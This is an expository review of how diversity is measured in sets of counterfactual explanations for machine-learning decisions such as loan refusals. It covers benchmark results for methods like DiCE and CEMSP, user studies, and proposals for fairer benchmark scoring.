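Here D is the length of the path between two points through the dense parts of the cluster, and d is the straight-line distance to the original point x. The first sum keeps the selected points apart, and the second keeps them close to x. The method then places each counterfactual near one of the selected points, just close enough to belong to the cluster, which guarantees that the counterfactual is valid.

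Matthews and colleagues compared methods on 30 datasets with k = 10, using the determinant as the diversity score. They report that ExDBSCAN had the highest determinant on every dataset, with values from 0.84 to 7.9. A determinant of this kind can't exceed 1 when it uses straight-line distance, yet 29 of the 30 values do. They used path lengths, which don't guarantee that limit, but this alone doesn't convincingly explain the high values, since a version of ExDBSCAN that selects its points at random never scored above 0.73. Until someone explains them, the size of ExDBSCAN's lead is weak evidence of how much more diverse its sets are.

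The other methods' scores stay within the normal range, but they leave out queries that fail. Growing Spheres samples ever larger spheres around the original point until it finds a counterfactual. Using a classifier trained to imitate the clusters, it scored 0.92 on a dataset of car prices, with a validity of only 14%. DiCE, also using such a classifier, scored 0.13 with a validity of 100%. The 0.92 therefore describes only the cases where Growing Spheres succeeded. If some of those sets also lost invalid members, that alone would raise their determinants.

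DiCE's validity is unclear because the text describes it both as perfect and as mostly below 50%. The detailed results give 100% on 23 datasets, 0% on six and no value on one. DiCE's average running time ranged from about 9 to 600 seconds, and ExDBSCAN's from under a millisecond to about 100 seconds.

### Four explainers on German credit data

Recourse Bench's diversity test is the most direct comparison of set-producing methods from different research groups. The table uses Ahmed and colleagues' results for sets of up to five counterfactuals, with straight-line distances averaged over the valid counterfactuals.

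| Model and explainer | Share valid | Average pairwise distance | Average distance to applicant | Spread ÷ distance to applicant | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network: DiCE | 100% | 1.073 | 1.104 | 0.97 | 438 |
| Neural network: CEMSP | 74% | 0.919 | 0.928 | 0.99 | 7 |
| Neural network: EMC-COLS | 97.6% | 0.883 | 0.799 | 1.11 | 119 |
| Neural network: Diverse Dist. | 100% | 0.263 | 0.227 | 1.16 | 1 |
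| Linear: CEMSP | 38% | 1.246 | 0.752 | 1.66 | 7 |
| Linear: EMC-COLS | 97.6% | 0.868 | 0.811 | 1.07 | 94 |
| Linear: DiCE | 100% | 0.794 | 1.023 | 0.78 | 341 |

On the neural network, DiCE's counterfactuals have the largest spread, about four times that of Diverse Dist., but they are also about five times as far from the applicant. The column that divides average spread by average distance reverses the order, putting Diverse Dist. first and DiCE last. Ahmed and colleagues do not report this ratio, which is a rough calculation from the published figures.

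For comparison, the ratio in the loan example, using straight-line distance, is about 0.08 for set A, which offers three sizes of pay rise, and about 1.4 for sets B and C, which offer three separate actions. The ratios for all four explainers on the neural network fall between these values, so their options are far from near-copies but less distinct than B's.

The reversed order is only suggestive, because a ratio of two averages can differ from the average of each person's ratio, and the gap between DiCE and CEMSP is too small to matter. It is safer to conclude that the large differences in spread on the neural network mostly reflect how far each explainer's counterfactuals are from the applicant.

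A high ratio doesn't guarantee a varied set of actions either. Recourse Bench's standard preprocessing turns each categorical feature into columns of zeros and ones, so a complete change of category adds at least 1 to the distance. If the German data went through this step, an average distance of 0.227 means that fewer than a quarter of Diverse Dist.'s counterfactuals can include such a change. Although most of the dataset's features are categorical, the options may therefore differ mainly in numbers, such as the size and length of the loan, or leave some categories part-way between two values.

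Diverse Dist.'s counterfactuals can be close to the original input and still change many features. In the main benchmark, on a different credit dataset with 20 encoded features, its counterfactuals for the neural network changed 6.5 features on average, compared with 2.2 for CEMSP, 2.9 for EMC-COLS and 7.8 for DiCE. Straight-line distance favours many small changes over one large one, so an applicant might still prefer an option from CEMSP.

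CEMSP has the largest spread and the highest ratio on the linear model, but only 38% of its counterfactuals are valid, and only 38% of people have at least one valid counterfactual. The two figures also match on the neural network, at 74%. This suggests that, for each person, either all of CEMSP's counterfactuals are valid or none are. Its spread of 1.246 on the linear model would then describe only the 38% of people for whom it worked, while DiCE's 0.794 covers everyone.

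DiCE's rank also depends on the model, since it has the largest spread on the neural network and the smallest on the linear one. Elsewhere in Recourse Bench, on the reoffending data with the linear model, DiCE's average distance from the original was 0.348 in the main benchmark but 1.245 when Ahmed and colleagues averaged over four random samples of people. The standard deviation between those samples was 0.079, so random sampling is unlikely to explain the gap. A difference in settings seems more likely, and that makes DiCE's exact values on the German data harder to trust.

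The running times are totals for all the people tested, measured on a laptop without using its graphics processor. If the test reached the benchmark's usual maximum of 50 people, DiCE took roughly seven to nine seconds per person and Diverse Dist. took a few hundredths of a second. DiCE's time might be acceptable for a refusal letter but would be slow for an interactive website.

### Which results carry over?

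Comparing the raw diversity scores of these studies would be a mistake, because they differ in almost every choice that affects a score.

| Comparison | Data and model | Counterfactuals per input | Diversity measure | What counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mothilal and colleagues | 4 datasets; neural network and linear | 1 to 10 | average pairwise distance, share of features that differ | valid counterfactuals |
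| Yuan and colleagues | 2 datasets; XGBoost | 5 | none | an input succeeds with one valid counterfactual |
| Furman and colleagues (DiCoFlex) | 5 datasets | 10, from up to 100 | hypervolume | random valid counterfactuals |
| Matthews and colleagues | 30 datasets; DBSCAN clusters | 10 | determinant, with path lengths | queries that succeed |
| Ahmed and colleagues | 1 dataset; neural network and linear | up to 5 | average pairwise distance | valid counterfactuals |

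Sharing a dataset doesn't make the papers' diversity results comparable. Three of the five papers use German credit data, but one reports no diversity score and the other two measure distance differently. Mothilal and colleagues divide changes in continuous features by the median absolute deviation (MAD) and score categorical features separately, while Ahmed and colleagues compute a single Euclidean distance over all features. *CounterFlowNet* uses two different evaluation protocols.

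The rule for choosing counterfactuals can also change how explainers rank. BayCon returns a large pool of counterfactuals, and two comparisons included both a random ten and the ten closest from that pool. In *DCFO*, which covers 50 datasets, the ten closest were the least diverse of all the sets, while the random ten were about as diverse as another explainer's set. In the ExDBSCAN comparison, the two selections had similar determinants on most datasets.

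Rankings within a study are more useful, especially when they recur under different distance measures. DiCE's counterfactuals were further from the original than those of DiCoFlex, ExDBSCAN, DiCE's own simple baselines, and the other three explainers in Recourse Bench's diversity test. The main exception is Russell's method on linear models. It is therefore reasonable to expect DiCE, at its usual settings, to suggest larger changes than most alternatives, but not to expect a particular amount of diversity.

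There is broader evidence that diversity and plausibility conflict. Bobek and colleagues compared eight algorithms on 140 datasets and tested whether differences in their rankings were statistically significant. Their own method produced the most plausible counterfactuals, but they found that greater plausibility often meant less diversity, particularly where features depend strongly on each other. Ranking the algorithms on each dataset avoids comparing scores on incompatible scales, but it doesn't show how much variety a person would lose.

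Running times need to be compared as carefully as diversity scores, partly because "DiCE" refers to several algorithms. In Yuan and colleagues' tests, DiCE-Random took 0.16 seconds to produce five counterfactuals for one person in the census data. The gradient-based version took over 1,000 seconds in the DiCoFlex comparison, but that was for 100 people, and the time reported for DiCoFlex leaves out the training of its generative model. That training time matters less to a lender with many applicants than to a researcher explaining a handful of decisions, because the lender can spread it over more explanations.

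## Do people benefit from more varied sets?

Benchmarks and method papers score sets by formula, but a high score is useful only if people do better with high-scoring sets. Researchers seldom check this. Choudhury and colleagues cite a 2021 survey of about 100 explainers, which found that only 21% had been tested with users and only 7% had been compared with other explainers in a user study. The field has grown since then. Upadhyay, Lakkaraju and Gajos (2025), in *Counterfactual Explanations May Not Be the Best Algorithmic Recourse Approach*, put the number of published methods at over 350.

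A few experiments do compare different numbers or kinds of explanation. None of those below varies diversity while keeping the number of counterfactuals fixed.

### One counterfactual or 23

In *Investigating the Intelligibility of Plural Counterfactual Examples for Non-Expert Users*, Bove, Lesot and colleagues (2023) compared explanations that give one counterfactual with explanations that give many. They recruited 112 people in Paris with little knowledge of AI or finance. Bove's thesis (2023) gives detailed results for 109 of them.

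Participants read about Swann, a 26-year-old freelance graphic designer whose loan application a model had rejected. One group saw a single counterfactual. A second group saw 23 from DiCE in a grid of cards. A third saw the same 23 with tools for comparing them, including feasibility ratings and buttons to sort and filter the cards. Everyone then judged statements about the explanation, such as whether the model would have approved a loan ten months shorter. Each group had about 36 people.

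| | One counterfactual | 23 counterfactuals | 23 with comparison tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers, out of 7 | 4.16 | 5.14 | 5.00 |
| Average satisfaction | 2.1 | 2.5 | 2.9 |
| People who added explanations of their own | 21 | 15 | 11 |
| People who called the explanation complex or hard to use | 9 | 17 | 17 |

The second group got about one more answer right than the first (p = 0.003), a difference of roughly 0.7 standard deviations. The third group did about as well as the second. The effect on satisfaction is less clear, because only the group with comparison tools was significantly more satisfied than the group with one counterfactual. The published paper's abstract says several counterfactuals improve both understanding and satisfaction, which is more than these results support.

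The study can't separate the effect of variety from the effect of number, because both rose together. Isolating variety would require showing some participants several near-copies, like the three pay rises in set A, and others the same number of different options, like set B. One of the third group's buttons comes close to this by keeping only the nearest counterfactual for each combination of changed features, which would cut set A to one card and leave set B whole. But using the button was optional and participants had other tools too, so its own effect is unknown.

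The seven questions were also about a counterfactual that all three groups could see, and they tested whether people understood it. The main argument for variety is that a larger set helps someone find a change they can make, which the questions did not test.

The open answers show how a set can mislead. Eight people in the second group and seven in the third thought changes from different cards could be combined. One of them advised borrowing less, finding a new job and waiting ten years, although these came from three separate counterfactuals. Someone who read set B this way would raise income, cut debt and raise savings by 0.30 each, which is three times the change needed. With a less regular model, the combination might not be valid.

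In the same set, DiCE also suggested raising Swann's savings in some counterfactuals and lowering them in others, and Bove warns that such contradictions can confuse people. A diversity measure that counts opposite changes as different actions would give such a set a higher score. Some of the confusion may be due to DiCE itself, though. Bove acknowledges that it was a poor match for the study's random-forest model and produced some unrealistic suggestions, such as a huge change in the loan amount.

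### When only one of two options fits

Upadhyay and colleagues tested what happens when the explainer lacks information about an obstacle. Participants acted as career counsellors for students whose internship applications had failed. For each student, they chose up to four courses to raise the student's skills enough for a model to accept a new application, in as few semesters as possible. Neither the model nor the explainer had the course timetable.

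In the third experiment, 102 people did some tasks with two counterfactuals and others with "reason codes", a ranked list of the three most important skills. Applications succeeded 88.1% of the time with two counterfactuals and 72.3% of the time with reason codes, a large effect (r = 0.51). The time to acceptance depended on how well the counterfactuals fitted the timetable. The best possible result was two semesters and the worst was three. The averages below include only successful applications.

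| Counterfactuals that fit the timetable | Semesters with two counterfactuals | Semesters with reason codes |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 2.00 | 2.01 |
| One | 2.13 | 2.34 |
| Neither | 2.95 | 2.36 |

When one of the two counterfactuals fitted, most people found it and finished sooner than with reason codes. When neither fitted, they usually followed one anyway, although a faster plan existed. Two ill-fitting counterfactuals were no better than one. In the first experiment, with 100 participants, people who saw a single ill-fitting counterfactual took 2.90 semesters. These results support giving a set to people whose needs are unknown, but only if the set contains something they can use. They are more consistent with expected minimum cost, which scores a set by its best option for each person, than with average distance.

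The researchers never directly compared two counterfactuals with one. In the first experiment, a single counterfactual led to acceptance 78.5% of the time, about 1 percentage point more than reason codes (77.2%). With two counterfactuals, the advantage over reason codes was about 16 points, but the participants and timetables also differed between the experiments. The researchers chose the second counterfactual to fit or clash with the timetable, without considering diversity. Participants were advising invented students, for a bonus of at most ten cents per application.

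Participants' stated preferences didn't reflect these results. In the first experiment, 74% preferred one counterfactual to reason codes, and in the third, 75% preferred two counterfactuals to reason codes. The second counterfactual seems to have helped people without making them like the explanation more, so a survey of preferences could miss the benefit.

### Do people rate diverse explanations more highly?

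In *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?*, Liedeker and colleagues compared automatic scores with human ratings. They used 85 counterfactuals about mushrooms, obesity and heart disease. Each of 167 people rated 12 of them on five questions, such as whether the explanation was understandable, plausible and satisfying. The researchers averaged the five answers into one quality score and correlated it with seven metrics, one of which they call diversity. That metric describes a single counterfactual:

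diversity = 2/(n(n − 1)) · Σᵢ<ⱼ (1 − NMI(fᵢ, fⱼ))

Here n is the number of features that the counterfactual changes, and the sum covers every pair of them. NMI, or normalised mutual information, is 0 if one feature carries no information about the other and 1 if each determines the other. A counterfactual scores highly if the features it changes share little information. The formula needs at least two changed features, so none of the nine counterfactuals in sets A, B and C would get a score, even though the sets differ greatly in variety.

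Across all 85 counterfactuals, the correlation between this metric and the quality score was between -0.1 and 0.1. It was negative on the mushroom data and positive on the obesity data, and there was no clear relationship on the heart data.

It is also uncertain whether the correlations are positive or negative. Participants answered on a scale from 1 ("definitely yes") to 4 ("definitely no"), and the paper doesn't mention reversing it. If the researchers didn't reverse it, a positive correlation would mean that people rated the higher-scoring counterfactuals worse. The overall result is weak either way, but it doesn't show whether people value variety within a set, because no participant saw a set of counterfactuals.

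In *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities*, Domnich, Veski and colleagues (2025) analysed another large collection of ratings, covering 30 scenarios rated by 206 people. The eight rated qualities include feasibility, completeness and trust, but none covers diversity among the options.

### How many options can people use?

Participants' answers in the Paris study suggest that 23 counterfactuals are a lot to see at once. Nearly half of the people who saw 23 complained of complexity, compared with about a quarter of those who saw one. One participant found the cards "a bit scattered" and wanted them grouped by category. The people who saw 23 still understood the explanation better, so the complaints don't show that 23 was too many to be useful. Bove recommends repeating the experiment with fewer counterfactuals.

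People seem to manage better when they see options in small batches. In *GAM Coach*, Wang and colleagues (2023) built a tool that shows five plans for getting a loan and lets the user mark which features are hard to change before asking for five more. They asked 41 crowd-workers to imagine being refused a loan and to find a plan they would accept. A typical participant saw about 15 plans, and participants took just under nine minutes on average. Thirty-three people chose a plan that reflected preferences they had entered, and eight chose a default plan.

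The study had no comparison group, so it can't show whether presenting 15 plans at once would have been worse, or whether 15 similar plans would have been just as good. Wang and colleagues argue that diverse plans are important because participants tended to save more than one (1.54 on average), but this is weak evidence, since two saved plans may be nearly the same. The participants' preferences are more informative. Nine of the chosen plans reflected a belief that the loan amount was impossible to change, while six reflected a belief that it was very easy to change.

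Extra options don't always give people a real choice. In the first study by Choudhury and colleagues, people sometimes picked a counterfactual only because the other one required an unacceptably large change.

Researchers have mostly used their own judgement to limit the number of counterfactuals in a set. Yadav and colleagues tested sets of up to 30 on simulated users because they thought people would struggle to evaluate more, but they didn't test that assumption on people. Mothilal and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of choice overload, which comes from consumer research and predates work on counterfactual explanations.

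### More explanations to choose from, and to hide

A person who receives a varied set of explanations can choose the one that suits them, but a provider that generates many explanations and shows only some can withhold those that don't serve its interests.

Brughmans, Melis and Martens (2023), in *Disagreement amongst counterfactual explanations*, measured how much room this gives a provider to choose which explanation to show. They ran ten counterfactual methods and two other explanation methods on 40 datasets with two types of model, producing 192,000 explanations. In one example, the model predicted a low income for a 26-year-old woman. Some methods returned counterfactuals that changed her race or sex, while two changed only her capital gains. A provider who wanted to hide the model's use of race could show one of those two.

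Feature exclusion is the share of features that at least one method leaves out of its explanation, and feature span is the share that at least one method includes. Across the ten counterfactual methods, exclusion averaged 99.6% and span 62–63%. A provider could therefore find a method that leaves out almost any given feature, and for most features could also find one that includes it. Exclusion was still about 97% among four methods that all aim to stay close to the original input.

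The exclusion figure is less alarming than it sounds, because a counterfactual that changes two features out of 20 already leaves out 90% of them. Any sparse method therefore scores highly even before the other counterfactuals are considered. Many of the omitted features may also have had little influence on the decision. Span is harder to dismiss, and it has the same formula as Smyth and Keane's feature diversity. It can measure either how much choice an applicant has or how much room a provider has to select an explanation, depending on who sees all the explanations.

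Brughmans and colleagues compared different methods, but they argue that the same ethical question of who decides which counterfactual to use arises when one method returns several. If the applicant sees all of set B, the lender cannot easily deny that debt and savings matter. If the lender generates set B but shows only B1, the variety has helped the lender. A diversity score for an explainer's full output therefore doesn't establish that anyone receives a varied set.

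Selection matters most when the two sides want different things, as a bank and a refused applicant often do, but it needn't be malicious. Brughmans and colleagues cite interviews in which practitioners said they dealt with conflicting explanations by using the method they knew best.

### What a set reveals about the model and other people

Enough counterfactuals allow someone to reconstruct the model, which is partly why Upadhyay and colleagues showed only two. The loan example illustrates how few it can take. Suppose an applicant who receives set B guesses that the model adds up weighted features, and that each option only just reaches the threshold t. Writing w₁, w₂ and w₃ for the weights of income, debt and savings gives three equations:

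0.70w₁ + 0.60w₂ + 0.20w₃ = t

0.40w₁ + 0.30w₂ + 0.20w₃ = t

0.40w₁ + 0.60w₂ + 0.50w₃ = t

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives w₂ = −w₁, and subtracting the third from the first gives w₃ = w₁. Setting w₁ to 1 gives t = 0.70 − 0.60 + 0.20 = 0.30. The applicant has recovered the lender's exact rule, which is that income minus debt plus savings must be at least 0.30.

Set A can't reveal this because only income varies in it. Set C gives the wrong answer, a weight of 0.75 for savings and a threshold of 0.55, because its members overshoot by different amounts. The set that serves the applicant best also reveals the most about the model. More complex models take many more counterfactuals to reconstruct. Giving each person only one counterfactual is a limited defence, because three applicants could compare their letters and solve the same equations.

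Whether this is a drawback depends on whose interests count. Lenders worry that applicants will make changes that satisfy the model without becoming better borrowers. An applicant who knows the rule can also work out an honest plan that none of the counterfactuals in the set offered. In their experiments, Upadhyay and colleagues accept the need for secrecy, but they warn that balancing it against applicants' needs may consistently favour institutions.

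Counterfactuals can also compromise other customers' privacy. Some explainers, such as DiCE-KDTree, return records from the training data, so an applicant who receives five counterfactuals may learn the incomes and debts of five real people. Even without names, an unusual combination of job, age and family can identify someone. Choosing varied records probably increases this risk, because the records furthest from the rest are often the most unusual.

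Leofante and Potyka's method also starts from real records, but its last step moves each one towards the applicant, so exact records usually don't appear in the results. However, a record already close to the threshold would barely move.

### Would a fixed, published rule help?

A lender could address the worry about selection by publishing a rule for choosing the set and applying it to everyone. If the rule names the explainer, its settings and the number of counterfactuals, the lender can't switch methods whenever an explanation mentions race. If the explainer uses randomness, as DiCE does, the rule must also fix the random starting points. Otherwise, the lender could rerun the search until it produced a convenient set. An applicant couldn't verify this alone, but an auditor with access to the model could rerun the procedure and compare the results.

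Publishing a promise to return the nearest counterfactuals makes the model easier to reconstruct. The applicant who solved the three equations had to guess that each option lay exactly on the threshold, but would not have needed to guess with such a promise.

A larger weakness is that the lender still chooses the rule. Showing only changes a person can make is sensible for recourse, but it would keep race out of every explanation, however varied the sets were. In the law-student experiment by Wachter and colleagues, the counterfactuals exposed the model's use of race because the search could change it. A published rule stops the lender from picking explanations case by case, but the lender can still choose a rule that hides the same feature from everyone. One remedy is to use separate rules, so that applicants see only changes they can make and auditors see counterfactuals in which any feature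 may change.

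## How could a benchmark score diversity fairly?

If applicants and auditors need different sets of counterfactuals, the same scores can't be used to evaluate both. A benchmark should therefore start with a statement of its purpose. Most of the steps below have a precedent in published work, and the word "proposal" marks those with no known precedent.

For an auditor, the benchmark should test how well a set of counterfactuals predicts the model's other decisions, for instance with the nearest-neighbour rule of Mothilal and colleagues. For an applicant, it should test whether the set contains a counterfactual they can use. The rest of the procedure is for applicants.

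### Request the same number from everyone

The benchmark should ask every explainer for the same number of counterfactuals, k, and repeat the test at several values, such as 1, 3, 5 and 10. Guidotti and Ruggieri (2023), in *Ensemble of Counterfactual Explainers*, vary k in this way, but their diversity formula shows how set size can distort a comparison:

diversity = (1/n²) · Σᵢ Σⱼ d(cᵢ, cⱼ)

Here n is the number of counterfactuals returned. The sum includes each counterfactual's distance to itself, which adds n zeros. If all the counterfactuals are 0.60 apart, the score is 0.30 for two counterfactuals, 0.40 for three and 0.54 for ten. An explainer that returns fewer counterfactuals therefore scores lower, even if they are just as far apart.

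Testing k = 1 shows how close an explainer can get to the original input when it doesn't need variety, and so how much proximity it gives up for the extra options. *A multi-criteria approach for selecting an explanation from the set of counterfactuals* (Stępka, Lango and Stefanowski, 2024) cites research on choice in which people did better with a limited number of alternatives, so k = 3 or k = 5 is a sensible main setting for applicants.

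### Filter before scoring

Next, the benchmark should remove counterfactuals that the applicant can't use, starting with invalid ones. *MCCE* (2021) generates many candidates and filters out every invalid one. Stępka and colleagues also discard counterfactuals that change forbidden features before comparing the rest.

A benchmark needs a cut-off for implausible counterfactuals. One proposal is to remove any counterfactual that is further from its nearest training examples than 99% of real approved applicants are from theirs. The benchmark should also remove exact duplicates. It can keep near-copies, because any similarity threshold would be arbitrary and the later measures can detect them.

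The benchmark must then report how many of the k counterfactuals remain. For example, set D contains B1 twice and B2 once. Removing the duplicate raises its average pairwise distance from 0.40 to 0.60, the same as set B's, so without the count a reader couldn't tell that D has two usable options instead of three. Guidotti and Ruggieri report this share, and only four of the eight explainers they tested returned at least 80% of the counterfactuals requested.

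The benchmark should also fix each explainer's k counterfactuals before running the filters. Otherwise, explainers will appear never to fail, as in the DiCoFlex comparison. An explainer may still select its k counterfactuals from a larger pool itself, but the benchmark should count the time this takes.

Failures can also distort averages across people. In experiments by Yadav and colleagues on reoffending data, FACE, an explainer that follows paths through dense regions of the data, gave only 12% of people an option they could carry out, compared with 67% for AR. Yet the average cost of a person's lowest-cost option was lower for FACE (0.29) than for AR (0.40). These averages must leave out people who had no option they could carry out, because their cost would be infinite.

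The benchmark can prevent this in two ways, depending on the measure. For cost and spread, it can compare explainers only on people for whom every explainer returned a full set, as Mothilal and colleagues did with DiCE and Russell's method, and report how many people that includes. For measures that can handle an empty set, it should include everyone, counting a person with no usable counterfactual as having zero actions to choose from and no affordable option.

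### A wrapper for explainers that return one answer

A benchmark can include these explainers by using a wrapper, which is code that runs an explainer several times and collects its answers into a set.

The simplest wrapper changes the random seed for each run. Mothilal and colleagues did something similar when they restarted a search from k random points. Changing the seed can't help a deterministic explainer, because every run would return the same counterfactual.

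Another wrapper forbids changes that earlier runs have used, as Russell's method does for linear models. A proposed generalization would freeze the feature that changed most and run the explainer again. Freezing every changed feature would be too strict, because if the first counterfactual changed all the features, the next run could not change any.

Guidotti and Ruggieri instead run ten simple explainers, each with a random sample of known cases and a random subset of the features that may change. They then select the k counterfactuals that best balance variety against distance. These random restrictions help produce variety, but a benchmark would need to apply them to one explainer at a time to show which explainer is responsible for the variety.

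The benchmark should report wrapped explainers separately from those designed to return sets, because some of the variety comes from the wrapper. Comparing the two groups is still useful, because if a wrapped explainer matches a method with its own diversity term, that term may not be adding much.

Both groups should have the same computing budget. Yadav and colleagues did this by limiting queries to the model, and also varied the limit. COLS satisfied about 70% of simulated people with 500 queries, while DiCE barely improved even with 10,000. The query limit is therefore unlikely to be the main reason for DiCE's low scores in their study.

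### Use one scale and one distance

In CEL, Furman and colleagues already standardize much of what a fair comparison needs. They scale every continuous feature from 0 to 1. For mixed data, they combine straight-line distance for continuous features with a count of changed categories, weighting each part by the number of features of that kind.

For sets of counterfactuals, adding up the absolute changes on the 0-to-1 scale may be better than using straight-line distance, which is smaller for many small changes than for one large change with the same total. A changed category can count as 1. An extreme income would still make the differences between everyone else's incomes look small, so the benchmark should repeat the ranking with median absolute deviation (MAD) scaling and report whether the ranking changes.

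Data preparation matters just as much. Yadav and colleagues tested two versions of their datasets, one with every category reduced to two values and one with fuller categories. On the reduced reoffending data, random search satisfied 30% of people and DiCE 0.4%. On the fuller version, random search satisfied 1% and DiCE 15%. Their ranking also reversed on the census data. The versions came from different sources, so the categories may not be the only cause, but a benchmark that let each researcher choose how to prepare the data could rank either explainer first.

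*CounterFlowNet* deals with a similar problem by reporting results under two published protocols, one that treats all features as discrete and one that keeps continuous features.

### Report the measures separately

Besides the number of usable counterfactuals, the benchmark should report five things:

- average cost
- average pairwise distance, as the measure of spread
- the number of distinct actions
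- the share of imagined people who have an option below a stated cost
- computing time, with any training time listed separately

Some faults of average pairwise distance matter less once the sets are equal in size and free of exact duplicates. It also has the same unit as cost, so readers can see how close it comes to its limit of twice the average cost. Yadav and colleagues use the fourth measure for satisfaction. Unlike the average cost of the lowest-cost option, it still works when an explainer finds no counterfactuals for some people.

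Each of these five measures has appeared in earlier work, but reporting them together is a proposal. A benchmark shouldn't merge them into one score. Guidotti and Ruggieri ranked explainers by their average position over all datasets, models, measures and values of k. Their method came first on tabular data, although four other methods scored slightly higher on discriminative power. Guidotti and Ruggieri also list two measures of diversity and one of plausibility, so if all the measures counted equally, diversity had twice the weight of plausibility.

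### Baselines and uncertainty

Scores are easier to interpret beside those of simple methods. One baseline should draw random values for the features that may change and keep the points for which the model gives the desired outcome. Random search had the largest spread of any method in the main comparison by Yadav and colleagues, so an explainer need not beat it on spread, but it achieves little if it serves no more people than random search does.

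A second baseline should pick approved people from the training data who are close to the applicant but differ from each other. Leofante and Potyka do this in the first three steps of their method. Showing applicants real records would raise privacy problems, but a benchmark on public data can use such records for comparison. Simple baselines can be strong, and *MCCE* acknowledges that a baseline without its data-generating step may do about as well as the full method when the dataset is large and few features are fixed.

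The benchmark should also show how much each score could change with different people, random seeds or trained models. In the diversity test by Ahmed and colleagues, CEMSP found a valid counterfactual for 38% of people on the linear model. If the test included 50 people, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 26% to 52%. The calculation should resample people and keep each person's set of counterfactuals together, because five counterfactuals for the same person are not independent observations.

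To measure the effect of the seed, the benchmark could run an explainer twice for the same applicant and compare the two sets. Leofante and Potyka's set distance would work for this, although they designed it for small changes to the input:

distance(S, T) = ½ · (average distance from each member of S to the nearest in T) + ½ · (average distance from each member of T to the nearest in S)

If one run returned set A and the next returned set B, the distance would be ½ × 0.02 + ½ × 0.40 = 0.21. For two single counterfactuals, the formula gives the ordinary distance between them, so the same measure works for both kinds of explainer.

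Retraining the model can also change a method's score. When Yadav and colleagues retrained their network with a different seed, the share of people satisfied on the reoffending data fell from 84% to 78% for P-COLS and from 66% to 56% for AR. The ranking of the methods stayed the same. CEL's five-fold cross-validation captures some of this variation, because it trains a new model on each of five splits of the data.

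Averages can also hide differences between groups. On the census data, one version of FACE satisfied 28% of white people but only 13% of others, so the benchmark should report results by group when the groups are large enough.

### A score card for sets A, B and C

The three loan sets would receive the following scores. The imagined people are the three from the earlier example of expected minimum cost. There is no computing time to report because the sets are invented, and no confidence interval because there is only one applicant.

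| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usable counterfactuals, out of 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Average cost (lower is better) | 0.32 | 0.30 | 0.67 |
| Average pairwise distance | 0.027 | 0.60 | 1.33 |
| Distinct actions | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| People with an option at 0.50 or less | 1/3 | all | none |
| People with an option at 0.80 or less | 1/3 | all | all |

B is at least as good as A on every row, and C beats B only on spread. An evaluator choosing for applicants would pick B.

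A serves more people at a cost limit of 0.50, but C serves more at 0.80. Yadav and colleagues say that small differences in the limit don't affect how methods rank, but this example shows that larger ones can. The benchmark should therefore report results at more than one limit.

The card also shows how merging the measures into one score would affect the ranking. If we rank the sets on cost, spread, actions and the 0.50 limit, then average the ranks, B comes first with 1.4, followed by C with 2.1 and A with 2.5. If we add three more measures of spread (the minimum distance, the determinant and the Vendi Score), B and C tie at 1.6, although the sets haven't changed.

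### Won't researchers just optimise for the score?

Once a benchmark publishes its measures, researchers can build explainers to do well on them. This creates the problem usually called Goodhart's law, in which a measure stops being a good one after it becomes a target. *Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation* (2022) explains how this can happen even to a valid score. A score found to track quality in existing systems may not track it in new systems built mainly to raise that score.

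*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak form of the law, in which over-optimising a measure is useless for the real goal, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. The paper proves that the outcome depends on how often the measure and the goal differ by extreme amounts.

Spread seems especially easy to inflate, because an explainer can keep raising it by proposing larger changes. In one test by Yadav and colleagues, optimising diversity satisfied none of the simulated people, while optimising sparsity or proximity satisfied about 10%.

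Optimising for a benchmark isn't always bad, however. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) found that simple methods could get near-optimal scores on measures of explanations for language tasks without making the explanations more faithful to the model. It attributes the problem to the measures, since benchmarks are meant to encourage people to optimise within the rules. On this view, a measure is suitable if its score can be raised only by making explanations better. Spread can be raised in other ways. The share of people with a manageable option is closer to a suitable measure, provided the imagined people resemble real ones.

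Judging explainers on measures they didn't optimise is a partial safeguard. Mothilal and colleagues did this with DiCE, and Guidotti and Ruggieri evaluated their method with a different distance from the one it used. Changing the measure tests a method only weakly if the two measures usually rise together. Yadav and colleagues' hidden costs are a better test, but this advantage shrinks when the same random procedure generates both the hidden costs and the costs used in the search.

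One proposal for a stronger test is to draw new cost functions from several different models each year, after researchers have submitted their explainers. The score card should also mark any measure that an explainer directly optimised, though the mark needn't count against the explainer. EMC-COLS would deserve its lead if it still ranked first with costs from a source its designers never saw.
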